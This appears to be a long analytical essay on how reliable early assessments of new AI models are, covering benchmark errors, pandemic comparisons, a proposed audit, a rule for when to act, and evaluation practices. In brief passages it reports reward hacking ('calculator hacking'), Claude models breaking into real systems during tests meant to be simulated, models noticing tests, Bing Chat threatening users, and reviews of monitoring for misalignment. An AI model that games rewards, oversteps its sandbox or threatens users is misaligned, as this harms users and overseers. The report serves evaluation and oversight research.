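| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Overreach | Too favourable | A few days at most | None known | No |
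| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Reporting error affecting three | Too favourable | 1 day | None known | Not for those three |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | Design error | Too favourable | Before publication | None | Yes, after stronger tests |
| The new lattice attack does not break US standards | None found | – | – | Advice to keep adopting the standards | Yes, so far |

Many of these 15 findings became well known because something went wrong, so failures are overrepresented and we can't calculate an error rate from them. The table is more useful for comparing kinds of error, although choosing a few different cases could change the comparison.

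### Patterns across the cases

Flawed study designs and claims that went beyond the evidence did more damage than arithmetic mistakes. The Marseille study, the Surgisphere paper and the misread DeepSeek figure are the only mistaken findings in the table known to have influenced regulators, trials or markets, and none of them depended on a miscalculation. The reporting errors in the RECOVERY announcement and METR's chart did not change the main conclusions. Proofs are an exception, since one wrong sign invalidated three of OpenAI's papers. COVID-19 research in general fits the pattern, since its study designs were weaker than usual but its arithmetic errors were no more common.

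However, even a large design error can do little harm. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, for a final total of 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

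Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts the group's summary, reports that every model's score rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The original scores were therefore still useful for choosing between models, but they understated the share of hard problems each model could solve.

Corrections usually came quickly when outsiders could check the finding. Bloom knew his own list of Erdős problems, users could compare the public Llama 4 with the version on the leaderboard, and DeepSeek stated in its report what its figure excluded. But access was not always enough, because someone also has to look, and whoever controls the publication has to be willing to change it. The journal took almost five years to retract the Marseille paper, although readers could see its main faults on the day it came out. METR publishes its code, yet its mistaken penalty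 probably went uncorrected for almost a year.

Several early decisions in these cases were reversed, at least in part. The WHO resumed its trial in less than two weeks, the FDA revoked its authorisation after 79 days, and Nvidia's shares recovered part of their loss the next day. The consequences were harder to reverse, because patients had already taken the drug and the trial had lost time. The FDA acted on new evidence about the drug, long before the journal retracted the Marseille paper.

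In the AI cases, the direction of an error depended partly on who made the claim. Meta's leaderboard result and OpenAI's three mathematical claims all made the companies' own models look better than they were. The verdicts that were too harsh, on GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, came from outsiders.

Four company claims are a small sample, and a broader check is more reassuring. Epoch AI ran its own tests of eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and compared the results with scores that the developers had published or, in one case, endorsed. None of the eight scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's, though the comparison could have missed an exaggeration of three or four points in any one score. Six of the seven scores that developers had published themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap across the seven was only 1.1 points,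 which could be chance. This fits Chan's view that developers' specific claims are usually correct even when their headlines mislead.

### How far the pandemic evidence carries over

People had to act on limited evidence in early 2020, as they do after a major model release. The cases differ mostly in how anyone could find out that a quick assessment was wrong.

Doctors could test hydroxychloroquine without a developer's cooperation because it was an old, widely available drug. Most leading AI models, by contrast, run only on computers that the developer controls or has approved. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that six had terms of service that restrict or might discourage benchmarking. The closest parallel from the pandemic is Surgisphere's data, which outside researchers could not inspect.

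A developer also has a financial interest in the verdict and can influence the test conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's press draft for GPT-6 Astra gave a score of 98.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, while the published announcement gave 99.99%. OpenAI said it always verifies scores before publication. The foundation that created the benchmark measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one. The model ranked first among public models with either scaffold, but a reader who saw only the higher score would have formed a very different idea of its ability.

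Second measurements are rare even when a model is easy to access. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included a third-party evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results, covering 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 98.2% of those pairs, only one party had reported a score. That party was often not the developer. Developers were the only source for about 15% of the results on agentic benchmarks and under 1% on safety benchmarks, so the usual problem is that nobody has repeated the measurement.

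When different organisations did report the same measurement, they often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found a difference of more than 5% in 94 of 181 such cases. In a broader count of all combinations with more than one reporting party, the share was 7.2%. Neither figure is an error rate, because neither allows for chance and some organisations had used different settings.

Developers also change models without renaming them, which makes it hard to tell which version a later test checked, whereas scientists give an important new variant its own name. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one it had evaluated. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times, though it publicly recorded at least some of the changes.

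Such changes can reverse a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Specifying a fixed version does not fully solve the problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a Claude model's answers in June and August under an identifier that Anthropic says it does not update. One measured bias had halved and a related one had stayed the same, perhaps because Anthropic had changed the software around the model.

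AI models can be tested faster than medical treatments. RECOVERY had to follow each patient for 28 days, whereas an evaluator can often repeat a test of a model within days. This speed let Facchini (2026) run the same experiment three times in 13 months for *Auditing a Moving Target*. Language models read a startup's pitch and decided how much to invest, while Facchini varied the founder's gender, origin and university. In all 16 runs, founders from elite universities received more money.

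A year later, the one model still available under its original name showed that bias in the same direction, but the elite premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its first value. The other three could not be retested in the same way because their providers had retired two and withdrawn one from the route Facchini had used. A fast test is therefore an advantage only while the model is still available. The tester also needs the original settings to repeat a result, and Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of published results lacked at least one of the settings needed.

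Findings about AI go out of date sooner than findings about drugs, and academic papers typically test models that are already behind the best available. Gringras ranked the models in 12,668 papers on an index of general ability. The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best one available when the researchers ran their tests, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most test dates were estimates, and for the 746 papers that stated a date, the gap was only 3.52 points. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A result from an old model can still be correct, as Gringras acknowledges, but readers may apply it to models that nobody tested.

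Because of these differences, the percentages from the pandemic should not be applied to AI. The 2% rate of reversed conclusions among COVID-19 trials can't be used to estimate the rate among model announcements, which have no registered main outcome and usually no later version. In both fields, though, the direction of a careful finding seems to deserve more trust than its exact size. Most preprints kept their conclusions while their numbers changed, the first estimate of Alpha's advantage had the right sign but too narrow an interval, and METR's doubling times have been steadier than its figures for single models. Kirgis's reversed result suggests that this holds only while the model stays roughly the same.

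### How an audit could measure the error rate

Nobody appears to have published an audit that scores a set of quick AI assessments against later answers, as researchers did for preprints. Several studies come close. Gringras measured how old the tested models were, not whether the findings were wrong. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined whether companies could have produced published leaderboard margins by privately testing many versions and choosing the best, but not whether any company had done so.

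The nearest example is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI researchers took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in these replies and used the counts to forecast the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

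The sizes were less accurate. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. For that model, assuming no change from its predecessor did about as well overall. Williams and colleagues also scored their own company's forecasts, and only those for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the outcome. But they decided in advance how they would measure success, which most people who judge new models don't do.

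A public audit could apply the same idea to assessments from many sources. The sample might include every model that a fixed list of developers releases over a year. For each model, the auditors would collect four assessments from the first 14 days after release: the announcement, the first independent benchmark score, the first evaluation by an institute or nonprofit, and one news report from a list of outlets chosen in advance. Fifty releases would yield about 200 assessments. The auditors should settle the sample before they know how any assessment turned out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that this is practical, since it fixed its protocol and a list of 17 published claims before judging whether the evidence for each was sufficient.

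Two people would write down each assessment's main claim in a form that a test could contradict. Other evaluators would then test the same version of the model with the original settings and again with other reasonable ones. A different result under the original settings would point to a reporting error or chance, and a result that disappeared under other settings would suggest a design error. If the result held but the claim went beyond it, the auditors would record overreach. They would count expired findings separately.

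Each claim would get one of four scores: it held, it held but the size of the effect was clearly different, it reversed, or nobody could test it. The last group could be large. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports with a reporting standard and found that some recommended details appeared in none of them. The auditors should publish the range of possible error rates, from the rate if every untested claim was right to the rate if every one was wrong.

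The retests would have to happen within about 60 days, because Anthropic replaced its first two Fable 5 versions after ten to twelve weeks. A second search after a year would cover public corrections and decisions that had relied on each claim. If 20 of 200 claims reversed, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. The uncertainty would be somewhat larger than this because several claims would concern the same model, but the estimate would still be far more informative than 15 famous cases.

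### When to act on a quick assessment

A decision maker who cannot wait for such an audit can still compare the cost of waiting with its benefit. Let p₀ be the probability that acting on the quick assessment is a mistake, and p₁ the probability that acting is still a mistake after a better assessment. L is the loss from a mistaken action, and D is the cost of the delay. Acting now has an expected loss of p₀ × L, and waiting has an expected loss of D + p₁ × L. It is therefore better to act now if

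D > (p₀ − p₁) × L

Suppose a quick assessment finds that a new model can break into company networks, and a government considers ordering the developer to withdraw it. The numbers in this example are invented. The chance that the order is a mistake is 20% now and would be 5% after four more weeks of testing. Waiting those four weeks would cause an expected $20 million in damage from attacks. A mistaken order would cost $200 million if the government could not easily reverse it.

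| Situation | Fall in error probability | Loss from a mistaken order | Value of waiting | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order is hard to reverse | 15 points | $200 million | $30 million | $20 million | Wait |
| Government can lift the order quickly | 15 points | $40 million | $6 million | $20 million | Act now |
| Order is hard to reverse, but the developer changes the model during testing | 5 points | $200 million | $10 million | $20 million | Act now |

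The second row shows why a reversible action needs less evidence. The third shows that waiting is less useful when the model may change before the better assessment arrives. A real order can be fairly reversible. For example, Anthropic's customers regained access to its two withdrawn models after 19 days in the summer of 2026.

Economists have studied the benefit of keeping an option open since the 1970s. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. But inaction can also cause irreversible harm. A government that restricts access to a model can restore it later, but once an attacker has published a company's data, the company cannot make it secret again. When inaction risks harm of this kind, D is large and the argument for waiting is weaker.

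The rule has two limits. It compares acting now with acting later, so it applies only if the quick assessment is strong enough to make action better than doing nothing. It also needs estimates of p₀ and D, which may come from the same assessment that the decision maker doubts. The decision maker can check how wrong these estimates would have to be to change the answer. In the first row of the table, the government should act at once if it thinks delay would cost more than $30 million.

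### The dispute over waiting for evidence

AI policy researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates. Those who favour evidence-based policy want evidence that is credible and specific enough to guide a decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts evidence from historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and tests in which people try to make a system fail, as well as from harm that has already happened. As the report points out, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm.

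An article by Bommasani and 16 others asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, for example, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

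Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the earlier article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. Such ties are a good reason to examine the argument closely, but they do not refute it.

Their own proposal distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it. A ban on releasing a certain model is substantive. Duties to register advanced models, commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents are process rules. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and are much less burdensome if they turn out to be unnecessary.

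Critics might answer that paperwork burdens developers and that disclosure could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that politicians would still have to find what they learned persuasive before passing any stricter rule. The point about promises is weaker for small companies, which have made fewer of them and have fewer staff to keep them.

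The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend more transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. The decision rule helps explain the agreement, since a reporting duty does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake, and it makes later assessments more accurate. The two sides still disagree about how soon a government should restrict a model that looks dangerous, and a reporting duty offers little protection if the danger arrives within weeks.

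The pandemic partly supports acting early, as long as the action also produces evidence. Doctors learned very little from treating patients under the FDA's hydroxychloroquine authorisation, whereas RECOVERY's investigators had a clear answer about the drug by early June.

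## Practices that make quick assessments more reliable

Evaluators, developers and readers can make quick assessments more reliable in several ways, but without an audit nobody can say how much each one would lower the error rate. In the last column of the table, "cases" means that individual assessments went better with the practice or worse without it, which is weaker evidence than a proper comparison. Most of the times listed are rough estimates.

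| Practice | What it addresses | Cost in time | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and analysis plans prepared before release | Design errors, overreach | Weeks or months, but before the release | Medical trials, cases |
| Private test items | Design errors | Weeks of writing | Cases |
| Exact checkpoint and settings named | Design errors, expired findings | Minutes | Cases |
| Confidence rating for each question | Overreach | Hours | Cases |
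| Dated public change log | Slow correction | Minutes per entry | Cases |
| Longer evaluation periods | Design errors | Days to weeks before release | Argument alone |
| Embedded assessors | Overreach, design errors | Weeks or months | Cases |
| Deployment simulation | Design errors | Mostly computing time | Measured on several releases |
| Regular trials run separately | Design errors, overreach | Months, outside the release schedule | One trial |
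| Checklist for readers | Overreach | About 20 minutes | Pilot with six preprints |

### What evaluators can prepare and publish

RECOVERY's investigators could enrol patients within ten days because most of the preparation was already done. Evaluators who choose the tasks, scoring rules and comparison models in advance can likewise spend release week running tests. A written plan also makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards. Williams and colleagues, who forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat a forecast of no change, and they reported that it did not.

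Private test items stop developers from training a model on the answers. Such training may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra dropped from a perfect score on ExploitBench to 39.0% on newer flaws. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, so those mistakes may go uncorrected for longer. An evaluator could publish a few sample tasks and let a second organisation inspect the rest, though the case for this compromise rests on argument rather than empirical evidence.

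Naming the exact checkpoint takes almost no effort, and it would have prevented much of the argument over Mythos Preview. It is not always enough, because many people assumed Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was the public version even though Meta had labeled it experimental. Evaluators should therefore also say whether customers can use the version they tested, and give the date and settings.

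British health officials rated their confidence separately for each property of Omicron, and those ratings held up well, but nobody has compared rated assessments with unrated ones. Evaluators could make such ratings more useful by checking, after a year or so, how many of their high-confidence answers were right.

A change log lets readers see when an evaluator has corrected an error, as METR did with its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. METR went further in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March, it published separate reviews of two versions of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the reviews differed (METR, 2026), and in May it did the same for a report on automated research (METR, 2026). People keep using retracted papers long after the retraction, which suggests that many readers will never look at a log, so an evaluator should also put the correction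 on the page with the original claim.

### Longer evaluation periods

Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, fix faulty ones and rerun them. The paper argues that this would reduce false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, in which they exaggerate one. But the developer's staff would have to supervise the work for longer, and the evaluation could delay the release.

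That argument is plausible, but it would be stronger if someone had given two teams the same model for different lengths of time and compared their results. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results had two weeks before publication, which was enough to form a useful opinion. But they were reading finished papers, and a computer had already verified some of the proofs, whereas evaluators of a new model have to produce the evidence themselves.

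More time is also of limited use to evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers. The paper proposes three levels of access, which would let developers save the most demanding evaluations for the releases that need them:

- For a minor update or a low-risk model, evaluators see the model's answers and receive minimal information about it.
- For a large jump in ability, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial information.
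- When a release decision depends on the results, they can examine all the internal workings, train the model further and receive comprehensive information.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company explained that it could not publish all the relevant evidence, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*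 (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could be as damaging as a redaction if people make decisions in the first weeks after a release.

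METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, are the best evidence so far of what such access can add. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

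Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested. A risk that is low only because models are weak will rise as later models improve.

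The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on November 5. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but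 it gave a misleading impression of how close the company was to a factor of two.

METR published its own estimate the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the old rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is about 27 weeks of one person's time, so evaluators could not do it for every release.

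Anthropic's data on unreleased models made a lasting acceleration in AI progress look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have thought that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace.

Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Readers can therefore tell where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

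Outside review can also improve a company's own work before the reviewers find anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a batch that their first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9, 41 days after the original announcement. A much wider search found no others as severe.

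Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the arrangement should reassure nobody because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it grants. The autumn reviews weaken part of this objection, since METR published conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's own. The point about authority is stronger. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

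METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on developers in other ways. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence, which would not require the company's consent.

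### Forecasting behaviour after release

OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses a different weakness of ordinary safety tests, which often use prompts chosen because they are difficult. Such prompts can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it will do so with ordinary users. Williams and colleagues used this procedure instead:

1. They took a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased model reply.
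2. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
3. They fixed the instructions for a grading model, which counted each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates were the forecasts.
4. After the release, they applied the same grading to real conversations and compared the rates.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rate than estimates based on "challenging prompts" (real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave) in six of the nine categories of forbidden content. The forecasts were closer in all four categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model, but in only two of the other five. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, though nine categories is a small sample.

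The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without properly doing what the user wanted. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors apparently arose because the simulation did not reproduce the real product's tools and other conditions closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimated that a perfect copy of those conditions would have reduced their worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They also found that the audit in the second step would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

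Random samples are poorly suited to finding very rare events. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, an auditor needs about 100,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Evaluators still need deliberately difficult prompts to look for rare and catastrophic behaviour.

Models also rarely showed signs of suspecting that the simulation was a test. They did so about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Outsiders can try a version of the method without OpenAI's private data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were weaker but still informative.

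### Slower trials on their own schedule

Answering some questions about a model requires testing people who use it, as well as prompting the model itself. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, which raised the fear that a beginner could use such a model to make a virus. That summer, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with language models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the beginners attempted basic laboratory tasks similar to those involved in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

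The models seemed to help with some individual steps, but they made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks. Most experts and forecasters had expected a difference, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. A high benchmark score was therefore a poor guide to what beginners could do with the model. The trial may have understated the danger, because some participants were slow to learn to use the models well. For example, 40% never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed.

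The organisers needed four people for more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while the trial was running. One organiser concluded in 2026 that rigorous trials cannot fit into release schedules, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The organiser proposed running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, with several models in each. Evaluators would still use benchmarks for every release, and the trials would show how far to trust them.

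This trial cost $1.9 million, no more than some biology benchmarks, so the organiser thinks the main shortage is skilled staff. METR (2026) argues for assessing a whole company at regular intervals, which it considers more promising for misalignment than an assessment tied to one model's public release.

Regular trials are safe only if a developer can act on a bad result. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Six months between trials may be too long if models improve quickly, and so far that interval is backed only by argument, without empirical evidence.

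### Questions for readers

Readers who can't run trials can still examine a claim before they repeat it or act on it. *Using an expert survey and user feedback to construct PRECHECK* (Turoman, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) presents a checklist for students and journalists who read preprints. The checklist covers the research question, the type of study, transparency and integrity, and limitations. Each part has a question that a reader can answer by skimming, and most have deeper questions about details such as the sample and the comparison group.

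Of the 54 experts asked to review a draft of the checklist, 26 replied. The team also tried the checklist on three well-regarded COVID-19 preprints and three that had been retracted. With the final draft, the deeper questions separated the two groups clearly, but the quick questions did so only weakly because the retracted preprints also got many positive answers. Six preprints are too few to validate a checklist, and the testers belonged to the team that had chosen the preprints. The result still makes sense, since it is easier to mention limitations than to design a sound study.

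Nobody has tested the following adaptation to claims about AI models, so it rests on argument alone.

1. What exactly is the claim, and what result would show that it is wrong?
2. Does it come from a developer's announcement, an independent test, a few informal trials or somebody's reading of another source?
3. Which version and settings did the testers use, when did they use them, and can customers get that version?
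4. Who ran the test, what did they have to gain, and can anyone else repeat it?
5. How many tasks were there, could the model have seen them before, and did its rivals face the same conditions?
6. Does the headline go further than the result?

In an invented example, a company releases a model called Heron and announces three days later that it "can replace a junior bookkeeper." Heron solved 46 of 50 bookkeeping exercises (92%), while the best rival solved 40 (80%). In a footnote, the company explains that it tested a research version of Heron with unlimited running time and took the rival's score from an announcement six months earlier.

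The claim about 50 exercises is specific enough to test, unlike the claim about replacing a bookkeeper. The seller supplied the evidence but has not published the exercises, so nobody else can repeat the test or check whether the exercises were in Heron's training data. Customers cannot buy the version of Heron used in the test. The rival may have had less time per exercise, and its developer may have replaced it since.

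The gap between the scores could also be due to luck. If both models had an 86% chance of solving each exercise, their scores would still differ by six or more out of 50 about one time in nine. The headline goes well beyond the result, because a bookkeeper also has to chase missing receipts and notice when an invoice looks wrong.

A reader can reasonably conclude that some version of Heron is good at short bookkeeping exercises, but not that it beats its rival or can do a bookkeeper's job. Before changing anything, an interested firm could have the public version redo last month's accounts and compare the results with its bookkeeper's.
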